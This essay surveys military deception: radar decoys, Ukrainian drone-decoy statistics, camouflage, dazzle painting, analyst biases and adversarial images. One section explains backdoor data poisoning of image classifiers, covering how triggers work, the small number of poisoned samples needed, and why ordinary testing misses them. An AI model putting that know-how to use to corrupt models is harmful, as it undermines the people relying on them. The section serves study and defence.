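Radar sends out radio pulses and measures what comes back. A small foam drone returns a weak echo, and Russia strengthens it with a Luneburg lens, a ball that slows radio waves most at its centre and less and less towards its surface, which bends their paths. In a ball of radius *R*, the refractive index at distance *r* from the centre is

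$$n(r) = \sqrt{2 - (r/R)^2}$$

A Luneburg lens is a ball whose refractive index falls from about 1.41 at the centre to 1, the same as air, at the surface. Parallel radar waves entering the ball bend towards a single point on its far side. Metal at that point reflects them back through the ball, and they leave as a beam aimed straight at the radar.

A plain metal ball sends most of the energy elsewhere. Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, the area that a large metal ball would have to present to return the same echo. For a plain ball this is π*R*². For an ideal lens with a metal backing, at wavelength λ, it is

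$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi^3 R^4}{\lambda^2}$$

At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, an ideal lens 20 centimetres across would have a radar cross-section of about 14 square metres, compared with 0.03 for a metal ball of the same size. These dimensions are only illustrative, and real lenses fall short of the ideal, but the gain is more than 400 times, so even an imperfect lens could return a much stronger echo than the ball. The gain shrinks at longer wavelengths, so a lens that gives a convincing echo on one radar may not do so on another.

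The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya both carry such lenses. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026) cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying the Parodiya is smaller and cheaper than the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, but has a similar radar signature.

The American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy is more elaborate. It records incoming radar pulses and transmits altered copies. Its design is secret, but Griessel (2026), in *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets*, uses a Boeing patent to explain the principle. The decoy splits and delays each pulse so that the echo seems to come from a longer object. It also adds the flicker that a jet engine's spinning blades would cause, and varies the signal's strength and polarisation. Like a lens, the altered signal makes a drone look bigger, but it also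 imitates features that a radar could use to classify an aircraft by type.

In each of these cases, the radar correctly measures a real echo, but the software or the operator draws the wrong conclusion from it. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, told reporters for Associated Press' *Operation False Target*, published in November 2024, that a drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. Seeing the drone doesn't always help either. A Ukrainian sharpshooter who had seen a downed drone stuffed with rags and foam said that crews can't tell armed from unarmed drones in flight, because the difference is inside. A second source helps only if it is unaffected by the deception and measures something that differs between the real target and the false one.

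Decoys made up more than half of Russia's drones in late 2024, according to estimates gathered by the Associated Press, but their share has been lower since. Anokhin uses official Ukrainian figures to estimate it at about 40% in the last quarter of 2025. In December, Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 2,066 were decoys. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026) implies about 37% for February 2026, and Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports an analyst's estimate of 30–40% for May. The share also depends on the size of the attack. On the night of 5–6 December 2025, Russia launched 653 drones, only about 300 of which were meant to strike targets.

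A crew that knows these proportions still can't tell which drone to ignore. If 40% are decoys and the crew can't tell them apart, each drone has a 60% chance of carrying a warhead, and letting it through is rarely an acceptable risk. Ukraine therefore tries to stop every drone, which is the response the decoys are meant to provoke. Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A crew that fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times what the enemy did.

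Cheap interceptor drones have weakened this argument. Ukraine's Sting costs about $2,500 by Maurin's figures, and *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May 2026. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine's interception rate fell. Even a decoy that costs little to shoot down can still occupy a crew while something faster arrives.

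It is harder to tell whether decoys help the armed drones beside them. On that December night, about 20% of the strike drones hit something, compared with 29% for the whole month, and Anokhin finds that large attacks generally have the lowest hit rates. He argues that their more important purpose is to exhaust the defences so that far more expensive missiles get through, in which case the drones' own hit rate is the wrong measure.

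Letting Gerbera decoy drones pass has become more dangerous because Russia has armed some of them. A crew can correctly identify a drone as a Gerbera and still misjudge the threat. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) describes the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version with a 25-kilogram warhead, half the usual load of a Shahed.

### Errors planted during training

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a classifier's training data before the classifier is in use. The crudest form is mislabelling pictures. If an attacker relabels enough photographs of missile launchers as lorries, the trained model will tend to report launchers as lorries. A test on correctly labelled pictures would expose this, but a test on pictures from the same tampered collection would count the wrong answers as right.

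A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small mark, to some training pictures and gives them all the label that the attacker wants. The trigger is the most reliable clue to this label, so the model learns to associate the two. Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so the model can learn this association without getting them wrong. *SATBA* (2023) defines the result for a poisoned model *F̂*:

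$$\hat F(x) = y, \qquad \hat F(\hat x) = y_t$$

Here *x* is a clean picture with correct label *y*, *x̂* is a picture with the trigger, and *y*ₜ is the attacker's label. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered.

Ordinary testing checks only the first equation. If the trigger appears by chance in one picture in 100,000, a test on 10,000 pictures will probably not contain it, and the reported accuracy will match that of an unpoisoned model. An attacker using an adversarial patch has to exploit what the model has already learned, whereas one who poisons the data chooses what it learns and can therefore use as the trigger an everyday object that nobody would think to remove.

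*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), an early demonstration, described a face-recognition system that identified anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as a person of the attacker's choice. A different pair had no effect. The paper reported that adding only about 50 poisoned samples to the training data could give an attack success rate above 90%. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

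Later researchers applied the method to overhead imagery. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes an experiment in which they added triggers and false labels to pictures from a public land-use collection, then trained a standard classifier on these and clean pictures together. Another group blended the trigger into the picture so that people inspecting the training set by eye couldn't see it. The survey also covers a physical test in which a poisoned model classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a 100 km/h speed limit sign.

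*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) tested software designed to tell a live face from a photograph held up to the camera. The poisoned software accepted fakes as live when the trigger was present. Its overall accuracy barely changed, so an administrator monitoring it would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Some detection methods were more vulnerable than others.

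A poisoned model can also mislead the person who is supposed to check it. *BadSR* (2025) describes an attack on super-resolution software, which turns a coarse picture into a sharp one. The attacker uploads tampered pictures to public websites and waits for a developer to train on them. The finished model sharpens ordinary pictures normally, but when a picture contains the attacker's trigger, it produces a different picture that the attacker has chosen. If an army used this model to sharpen drone footage containing the trigger, both the classifier and the analyst would receive the attacker's picture. The analyst could discover the substitution only by going back to the original footage.

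Researchers ran all of these demonstrations on models they had trained themselves. People fear that armies could poison an enemy's targeting software, but there is no publicly documented case. The public record is a poor guide, though, because neither an army that planted a backdoor nor one that found it would have much reason to publish.

An enemy might be able to corrupt training data without having access to it. Armies retrain classifiers on photographs of enemy equipment, and the enemy decides how that equipment looks. Suppose the enemy paints the same odd stripe on every dummy tank and lets the other side discover that the tanks are dummies. The other side's staff would label the photographs correctly, and a model trained on them might learn to associate the stripe with dummies. If the enemy later painted the stripe on real tanks, the model could mistake them for dummies. In this hypothetical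 case, the trick would also work on human analysts, since they learn from the same photographs.

False reports can shape an analyst's expectations in much the same way. After the fake call for help at Pokrovsk, Maurin's side kept pretending to hold ground while it evacuated survivors from elsewhere. Anyone who believed those reports would have been inclined to interpret later, ambiguous evidence to fit them.

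Deception can be harder to detect and correct in a machine than in a person. An analyst who learns that a source was false can revisit the conclusions that depended on it, if imperfectly. A trained network contains no record of which pictures shaped which parameters, so its owners may have to find the bad pictures and retrain it. A misled analyst's errors also tend to show up in everyday work, where colleagues can object, whereas a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. And if an army installs the same poisoned model on a thousand drones, they will all fail on the same trigger, while a thousand analysts with different teachers would be less likely to share the same error.

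### Faked satellite pictures

A forger can also make the picture itself, without tampering with the scene or the sensor. The practice is old, but AI tools have made it easy to add smoke or rubble to a real satellite image from a public map service. In *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran*, Tuquero (2025) found AI-generated pictures and video game clips circulating within two days of the American strikes in June 2025. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that The New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-made images and videos in the first two weeks of the 2026 war.

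Some of these were supposed satellite images. DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined one that showed black smoke over Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery, posted by an account impersonating a Chinese satellite-intelligence company. The oil tanks were real, but the plumes were copies of one another, all at nearly the same stage of the explosion. Another picture still had Google's Gemini watermark in the corner. Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* traced a picture supposedly showing an American strike on decoy aircraft painted on the ground to Google's AI tools.

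These fakes reached the public, but none of the cases shows one deceiving a military analyst or targeting software. An intelligence service with its own satellites can take another picture. Journalists and independent analysts depend more on commercial images, and satellite companies had restricted access to those during the war so that the images wouldn't help anyone choose targets. The restriction removed a second source when people needed one to check the fakes. The satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to help confirm that some circulating pictures were fake, according to an AFP report in Dawn, but a reader without such an archive has to judge a picture by its appearance.

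Software that checks pictures for signs of forgery has the same difficulty if it receives only the picture. When DW ran one image through a detection tool, the tool rated it likely to be AI-generated with 73% confidence, but DW cautioned that such tools also flag genuine pictures. DW got firmer answers by comparing pictures with other images. The Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, published "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that a drone had supposedly destroyed. DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles, and found that it showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The "after" picture was AI-generated.

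But Iran really had attacked that base, and authentic satellite images showed damage there. Someone who spotted the forgery and concluded that the base was intact would have avoided a false alarm but missed real damage.

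## What defeats human observers?

Someone who rejects a forged picture of a burning base, and so overlooks the real damage there, sees the picture correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it. A deceiver can also interfere earlier, by affecting what people can pick out of a scene or what they pay attention to.

### Breaking up an outline

Military camouflage relies largely on two principles that naturalists first described in animals. One is background matching, in which the animal or vehicle takes on the brightness, colour and texture of its surroundings. This is rarely enough. According to *Disruptive coloration and binocular disparity*, small breaks where the pattern on the body meets the pattern behind it can still reveal the outline, and an animal that moves between habitats can't match all of them. *Disruptive Colouration and Perceptual Grouping* adds that a shadow can give away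 even a perfect match.

Disruptive coloration breaks up the outline by placing strongly contrasting patches next to each other, especially at the edge of the body. Early in visual processing, the brain detects sharp changes in brightness, which it later joins into the outlines of objects. If a black patch runs off the edge of a pale green vehicle, the change from black to green may be sharper than the change from vehicle to background. The viewer then tends to join the wrong edges, and may see every patch without seeing a vehicle.

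Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, measured how much colour matching slows people down. They inserted a soldier into photographs of Dutch dunes and of a street in Amsterdam, and timed six people as they searched. In the dunes, the search took 0.88 seconds on average when the suit's colours came from the dunes and 0.67 seconds when they came from the city. Matching colours also slowed the search in the city, but by less than a tenth of a second. People failed to locate the soldier in only 0.3% of trials.

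The suit therefore delayed detection much more than it prevented it. However, every picture contained a soldier, and a patrol scanning a hillside that is probably empty has less reason to keep looking.

### How much detail does an observer need?

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, found a way to predict what an observer can make out at a given distance. He measured the sharpness of an image by the number of cycles, or pairs of dark and light bars, that an observer could distinguish across the width of the target. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) reports his finding that a group of observers had a 50% chance of detecting a target at about 1 cycle, classifying it (which Johnson called recognition) at 4, and identifying it at 6.4.

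A formula from 1974 extends this to other probabilities. If *N* is the number of cycles an observer can distinguish and *N*₅₀ is the number needed for a 50% chance, then the chance of success with unlimited time is

$$P_\infty = \frac{(N/N_{50})^E}{1 + (N/N_{50})^E}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,(N/N_{50})$$

Suppose a drone's camera shows 8 cycles across a tank at 1 kilometre, and half as many each time the distance doubles. The formula then gives these chances:

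| Distance | Cycles | Detection | Classification | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 8 | over 99% | 94% | 69% |
| 2 km | 4 | over 99% | 50% | 19% |
| 4 km | 2 | 94% | 11% | 3% |
| 8 km | 1 | 50% | 2% | under 1% |

At 4 kilometres, the operator almost always notices that something is there but can rarely tell what it is. Distance therefore helps a decoy, which only has to reproduce as much detail as the observer can make out. An army that can force enemy aircraft to fly higher can use cruder dummies.

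Limited time lowers these chances further. If τ is the average time that observers take to find the target, the chance of finding it within time *t* is

$$P(t) = P_\infty\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

An operator who moves on after half the average time will find only 39% of the targets that a patient one would.

The number of cycles needed to make out a target varies with contrast, clutter, viewing angle and the observer, but engineers often omit such conditions and reduce Johnson's work to a rule that detection takes four pixels. In a 1969 experiment on recognising letters and symbols, individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%, yet Sjaardema and colleagues found that later models still mostly left out differences between people. Some parts of a target also matter more than others. To identify an F-100 fighter in photographs, observers in a 1970 study had to make out its engine intakes and the position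 of its fuselage. Covering a few such features might prevent identification even in a sharp picture.

### Dazzle painting

A ship at sea is hard to hide because the light and the water behind it keep changing. In 1917 the British began painting thousands of ships in bold, contrasting shapes, known as dazzle. These were intended to make German submarine commanders misjudge a ship's course and speed rather than hide the ship.

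A torpedo was slow enough that the commander had to aim ahead of the ship. If the ship moves at speed *v*ₛ and the torpedo at *v*ₜ, and θ is the angle between the ship's course and the line from the ship to the submarine, the commander must aim ahead by an angle δ, where

$$\sin\delta = \frac{v_s}{v_t}\,\sin\theta$$

Distance doesn't appear in the formula, so a commander could misjudge it and still hit. Misjudging the course matters more, but how much depends on where the ship is heading. Suppose a commander fires a 35-knot torpedo at a 150-metre ship that is 750 metres away and moving at 22.5 knots, but thinks the bow points 10° further away than it does. If the ship is crossing at right angles to the line of sight, the torpedo hits about 9 metres behind its centre. If the ship is moving away at 45° to the line of sight, the torpedo misses, passing about 160 metres behind the centre.

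In *Dazzle camouflage*, Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024) tested whether paint could cause an error of that size. Sixteen people looked at images of a model of the liner Mauretania, in plain grey or one of five patterns, and turned an icon on a chart to match the ship's apparent heading. The most effective pattern was a grid of circles that shrank towards the bow, as they would on a surface slanting away from the viewer. It shifted the perceived heading by about 10°. The Mauretania's actual wartime pattern shifted it only about 1° more than plain grey did.

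People in the experiment also made an error that the paint did not cause. They tended to see ships as travelling parallel to the horizon, even when the true heading was up to about 30° off. This horizon effect was at least three times as large as the shift caused by any pattern. It was largest for the grey ship, so the dazzle patterns seem to have weakened it, perhaps because their lines made the ship's shape easier to make out. The two errors added up on some headings and cancelled out on others.

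When Lovell and colleagues used these errors in simulated torpedo attacks, the patterns gave little or no overall benefit compared with grey. But the horizon effect was weaker in people with more sailing experience. If submarine commanders had largely overcome it, a strongly slanted pattern could have protected long, fast ships at a distance.

Earlier evidence had made dazzle seem far more effective. In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that it caused errors of up to about 60° in the perceived course of model ships. Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, reanalysed his data and attributed only about 7° to the paint and 19–23° to the horizon effect. Their university, Aston, says that Blodgett's participants knew about camouflage and included a naval lieutenant but still showed the horizon effect, which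 makes it less certain that experience would have protected a submarine commander.

Shipping losses can't settle whether dazzle worked. Submarines hit 3,725 Allied ships in 1917, up from 1,523 the year before, but submarine activity had tripled. The number fell to 1,649 in 1918, after the British introduced convoys. Dazzle may also have worked in ways that the experiments didn't measure, by hiding a ship's type or by making estimates of its course more erratic without biasing them in one direction.

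### Missing what is in plain view

People also miss things they could easily see. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators overlooked submarines late in a watch. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps. Twelve times in each half-hour, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the later ones. Most of the decline came early, so a commander who wants alert observers has to change the watch often.

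People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, false alarms fell as misses rose. People needed stronger evidence before they would report a target, but their ability to tell targets from other objects had changed little.

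A higher threshold for reporting a target keeps overall accuracy high when targets are rare, but it is a bad policy if a miss kills people and a false alarm wastes a minute. An enemy can exploit it by doing nothing for a long time. After months of empty roads, the analyst will miss more of the vehicles that appear, even if they have no camouflage.

Observers may also overlook something conspicuous because they are looking for something else. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla, which was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

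None of 25 people without medical training noticed the gorilla either, so expertise hadn't caused the blindness, though it gave little protection against it. The radiologists were still much better than the untrained group at their assigned task of finding nodules, and missing the gorilla didn't make them worse at it. A similar miss is more dangerous for an intelligence analyst counting tanks, because the enemy may be preparing something that nobody has asked the analyst to look for.

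### Strengthening what the enemy already believes

An observer who notices everything may still interpret it wrongly. Deception planners exploit this with Magruder's principle, which holds that it is easier to strengthen a belief the enemy already has than to change it. The principle is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 paraded a small force in front of a Union commander already inclined to think he was outnumbered. *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, the opening of a US Army manual on battlefield deception, gives the Normandy landings as its main example. The Allies knew from decoded messages that Hitler expected an invasion near Calais, so they gave him evidence that it would happen there.

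The principle holds even if the enemy weighs evidence perfectly. Suppose a staff officer thinks there is an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) that the attack will come at Calais. A false report then arrives that would be three times as likely if Calais were the target as if it weren't. A perfect reasoner would multiply the odds by three, to 12 to 1, and become 92% sure. An equally strong report pointing to Normandy would only reduce the odds to 4 to 3, so the officer would still expect Calais. The difference is probably larger for real people, who tend to examine unwelcome evidence more closely.

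The deceivers built their plan on what the enemy already believed in 110 (84%) of 131 historical cases listed in the manual. Such plans were more likely to achieve surprise.

A deceiver can also create a belief first and then exploit it. Early in 1942, German stations jammed British radar at the same time every day, until the operators attributed the interference to the atmosphere. On 12 February, three German warships escaped from Brest under cover of the jamming. The British did something similar in August 1943. They had repeatedly sent small groups of fast Mosquito bombers to Berlin by the same route, and on the night they attacked the German rocket centre at Peenemünde, eight Mosquitoes on that route drew 203 fighters to Berlin. The main force lost 40 of its 597 bombers, and by one German estimate, it could have lost another 160 without the diversion.

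Analysts are vulnerable to the same conditioning. Before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, it announced that its troop movements were exercises. *Deception*, a CIA journal article by the US warning specialists Davis and Grabo, reports that many American analysts accepted this because earlier announcements had always been accurate. Some reports written after the invasion still described the exercises as if they had taken place.

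Deceivers can sometimes succeed just by leaving the enemy unsure where an attack will come, without making them believe anything false. If an attacker threatens *n* equally plausible places and the defender can guard only one, the chance that the attacker's chosen place is unguarded is (*n* − 1)/*n*. This chance is 50% with two places and 67% with three, and it keeps rising as long as each threat remains believable. When the Allies planned the invasion of Sicily, they abandoned several false threats because the Germans might have noticed that Sicily was almost the only place not under threat.

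Suspicion is only a partial defence. The US Army manual describes how, early in the war, Belgian authorities captured genuine German attack plans from a plane that had made a forced landing, and took them for a trick. In North Africa, the Germans captured a British map that falsely showed rough ground around the end of a defended ridge. They believed it and attacked the ridge directly, as the British had hoped. Observers who dismissed more documents as plants would be fooled less often but would reject more genuine ones.

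### How often does deception work?

The best-known figures come from Barton Whaley, who studied 168 battles fought between 1914 and 1968. According to a summary published with Davis and Grabo's article, attackers who achieved intense surprise far exceeded their goals in 17 of 50 battles and lost only one. Attackers without surprise lost 30 of 50 and far exceeded their goals in one. The average casualty ratio favoured the attacker by 15 to 1 with surprise and by 1.7 to 1 without it. Deception was a main or significant cause of 82% of strategic surprises and 57% of tactical ones, while secrecy alone explained very few.

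These figures show that surprise and victory went together, but they probably exaggerate what deception contributed. A few very one-sided battles can dominate an average of ratios. An army with the time and staff to plan a deception is also likely to have planned the attack well. And histories are more likely to record a successful deception than one that nobody noticed.

Even the deceivers can be wrong about what worked. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies pretended to threaten Norway. When decoded messages showed that German troops were staying there, the Allies concluded that the ruse had succeeded, but Hitler had kept the troops there for other reasons.

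In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington drew 40 battles at random to avoid favoring famous cases, and found deception in 30–53% of operations. He contrasts this with earlier estimates of over 80%. Whaley's 82% is a share of successful strategic surprises, not of all operations, so it doesn't conflict with the lower figure.

### Dummy tanks, dummy launchers and a false call

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces in Kosovo for 78 days, and the Serbs set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges. For much of the campaign, NATO pilots stayed above 15,000 feet, or about 4.6 kilometres, to avoid air defences. That distance helped even crude dummies. After the war, a NATO team checked the pilots' reports against other evidence, including inspections on the ground, and General Wesley Clark presented the results in September 1999:

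| Target | Hits reported by pilots | Hits confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 181 | 93 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 317 | 153 |
| Artillery and mortars | 857 | 389 |
| Other military vehicles | 600 | 339 |
| Total | 1,955 | 974 |

The team confirmed only half of the hits. It excluded hits on decoys, but also repeated hits on the same vehicle and hits for which it found too little evidence. In 2000 Newsweek reported that US Air Force investigators in Kosovo had found the remains of only 14 tanks. NATO's defenders replied that the Serbs had removed wrecks. Neither count includes the real vehicles that pilots never noticed, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the Serbs hid their army.

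In the summer of 2022, Ukraine began using American HIMARS rocket launchers to destroy Russian ammunition depots. It also built wooden copies of the launchers as decoys. In August, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that Russian drones had spotted the decoys and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which had fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have hit more launchers than the 16 the United States had sent by then.

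Ukraine had an interest in publicising this success, and no independent source has confirmed the number of missiles. Russia's excessive claims are consistent with Ukraine's account, but could also have been propaganda. The ruse fits Magruder's principle because Russian officers expected to find launchers and wanted to report them, and a drone's camera showed too little detail to correct them. It was also cheap, since even commercially made decoys cost €30,000 to €150,000 according to Robitaille, much less than a cruise missile.

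The fake radio call at Pokrovsk worked without anyone having to believe it. Maurin's side needed to know who held the trench at Kotlyne because its men were due to occupy it the next day. The Russians inside had good reason to think that a call for help from their own trench was false, but they couldn't rule out that a Ukrainian was hiding nearby, and checking seemed to have little downside. When they came out to look, they revealed their presence and showed that they apparently had a prisoner. This is one participant's account, but it illustrates that although investigating every doubtful signal makes observers hard to fool about what is there, it also makes them easy to provoke into moving.

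### Where machines do better

Software doesn't get tired or bored, so a detector applies the same threshold to the last frame of a video as to the first, however long the road has been empty. A model can learn to under-report rare objects if its training data contain few of them, but this tendency doesn't grow during a shift. Software can also examine every frame. Twelve hours of video at 30 frames a second contain about 1.3 million frames, which would take a person 360 hours to view at one frame a second.

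Machines can also use light that people can't see. A net that looks like the surrounding leaves may reflect infrared light quite differently. Robitaille describes multispectral sensors, which measure 3 to 15 bands of wavelengths, and hyperspectral sensors, which measure hundreds and can help identify what a surface is made of. An analyst's screen mixes only three colours, so it can show only a few bands clearly at once, while software can compare all of them at every point. But hyperspectral sensors are still too expensive for most drones.

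In ordinary photographs, the machine's advantage is less clear. Van der Burg and colleagues ran YOLOv4-tiny, a small object detector, on the pictures that their six volunteers had searched. It was generally less confident about soldiers that the volunteers took longer to find (the correlation between confidence and search time was −0.65). But a suit with a high-contrast pattern in dune colours was hard for the detector to find in both the dunes and the city, whereas the volunteers had more trouble in the city with suits in city colours. The experiment didn't compare misses or false alarms, because every picture contained a soldier.

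Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection*, compared how accurately their model and eight people could tell whether a picture contained a camouflaged object. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of targets found and the share of empty pictures correctly passed. The model scored 89.9%, and the people averaged 76.8%. However, the people saw one picture a second, and software inferred from their brain signals alone whether they had noticed a target, so some of the errors may have been the software's. The model had also trained on similar pictures. *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets* found that trained people could locate a camouflaged target after seeing the scene for 50 milliseconds.

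People still improved the result when Yang and colleagues used their answers selectively. Replacing the model's answers with human ones on the 20% of pictures where the model was least certain raised balanced accuracy to about 93%. Replacing them on 40% reduced it to about 90%, because people were now overruling model answers that were mostly right. People could easily see when the model had reported an object in an empty picture, but they also had trouble seeing the camouflaged objects it missed.

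## Do the same images fool people and machines?

People and machines can miss the same camouflaged object because it is hard to see. It would be more surprising if people also fell for a pattern computed to fool a machine. If they did, an army could deceive both a detector and the analyst using it with a single image. Researchers have disputed since 2018 whether this happens. Their findings depend on how long participants look, which answers participants can give, and which model was used to compute the pattern.

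### A glance at an altered picture

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, treated human vision as another model whose internals an attacker can't see. They computed each perturbation (a set of changes to a picture's pixels) against ten image classifiers at once, to make it more likely to fool people too. They also gave each model a filter that blurs a picture towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations pushed cats towards "dog", spiders towards "snake", broccoli towards "cabbage", and the reverse. They changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, enough for people to see the changes on a screen.

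Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by bursts of black-and-white noise, and then chose between two labels. Any added noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed's group also showed pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed two test models' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images, while attacks with the upright perturbation succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one.

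In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, a person might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the attack had altered to make a machine more likely to label it "dog". People chose the attacker's label more than half the time, which poor picture quality alone can't explain. The bias was clear only when they answered quickly.

People given unlimited time to look generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Extra time may let the brain correct a first impression using feedback connections, which these models lack. Or people may have weaknesses of their own that an attack computed on such models can't exploit, in which case a better attack could still fool them.

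### Small shifts without a time limit

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe five main experiments, but the first is the 2018 experiment, with the same 38 people, so it counts only once as evidence. They estimate that the perturbation raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped version. They also repeated the cat-and-dog task with 50 other people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation the right way up and 8.9% with it flipped. They accept that the perturbation may have hidden some of the details that distinguish cats from dogs, which would account for part of the original effect.

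Their new experiments used much weaker perturbations and avoided this problem by showing two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. One version of an omelette might be pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People looked for as long as they wanted and said which version looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. When the perturbations changed no pixel value by more than 2 levels, people picked the version pushed towards the category they were asked about in 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A model that had not been used to compute the perturbations did so in 85.3%.

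The human bias grew as the cap rose to 16 levels, and averaged about 5 to 7 percentage points across all sizes. With nearly 400 people in the experiment, even a shift this small is unlikely to be chance. But when people had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few errors, even at 16 levels. Veerabadran and colleagues are more concerned about pictures that reach very large audiences, where a slight bias in each viewer could add up. That bias would matter much less to a sentry deciding whether a shape is a tank.

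When people compared pictures perturbed using self-attention networks with pictures perturbed using older convolutional networks, they more often chose the self-attention pictures as looking more like the attacker's class. Convolutional networks build up their answer from small neighbouring areas of a picture, while self-attention networks can relate distant parts directly. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, so they may have affected people more because they altered visible shapes.

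### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told volunteers that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels and asked them to guess those labels. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an influential early classifier, had labelled as familiar objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. People chose the machine's label 74% of the time when the alternative was a label drawn at random from the other pictures. Three further experiments used the same pictures with different tasks, and four used other kinds of adversarial image, including the 3D objects made by Athalye's group. In each of these seven experiments, most people did better than chance.

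In reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argued that counting the people who beat chance overstates the agreement between people and the machine. In one version of the task, people chose from all 48 labels, and anyone who matched the machine on just two of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. By this measure, about 90% of people agreed with the machine, but so would 45% of people who couldn't see the pictures. On average, people matched the machine on only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people matched it on half.

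People's agreement with the network also depended on which wrong answers they were offered. One pattern that a network had labelled "volcano" contained a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess if the other options are random, but much harder if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which might also involve an orange curve. Over ten such pictures, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with plausible ones. Guessing would give 25% in either case. The network had been over 99% confident with 1,000 labels to choose from. Dujmović and colleagues also generated new pictures resembling television static, and people did no better than chance on them.

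They used their own judgement to pick the tempting labels and make the task hard, so 28.5%, like 74%, is not a natural rate of agreement. Their stronger evidence comes from pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike. People agreed with the networks no more on these pictures than on others, though they should have if people and networks relied on the same cues.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list can't express this difference. Someone who guesses that a machine labelled an orange curve a volcano hasn't been fooled, and has already been given a strong hint that something is wrong with the picture. Guessing the label could help an investigator explain a machine's error afterwards, but these experiments didn't test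 whether an operator would spot the error without being told.

### Changes that people do see

The perturbations described so far came mostly from ordinary models. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, also computed perturbations on models that had undergone adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures to teach a model to resist similar attacks. The perturbations from these models affected people far more.

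They limited the overall size of each perturbation instead of capping the change to each pixel value. If δᵢ is the change to the *i*th value, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), the size is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Their pictures contained 150,528 such values, so turning an all-black picture white would be a change of about 388. Two photographs from their collection typically differed by about 130. The main experiments allowed perturbations of up to 30, less than a quarter of that distance. Random noise of this size does not stop people from recognising objects.

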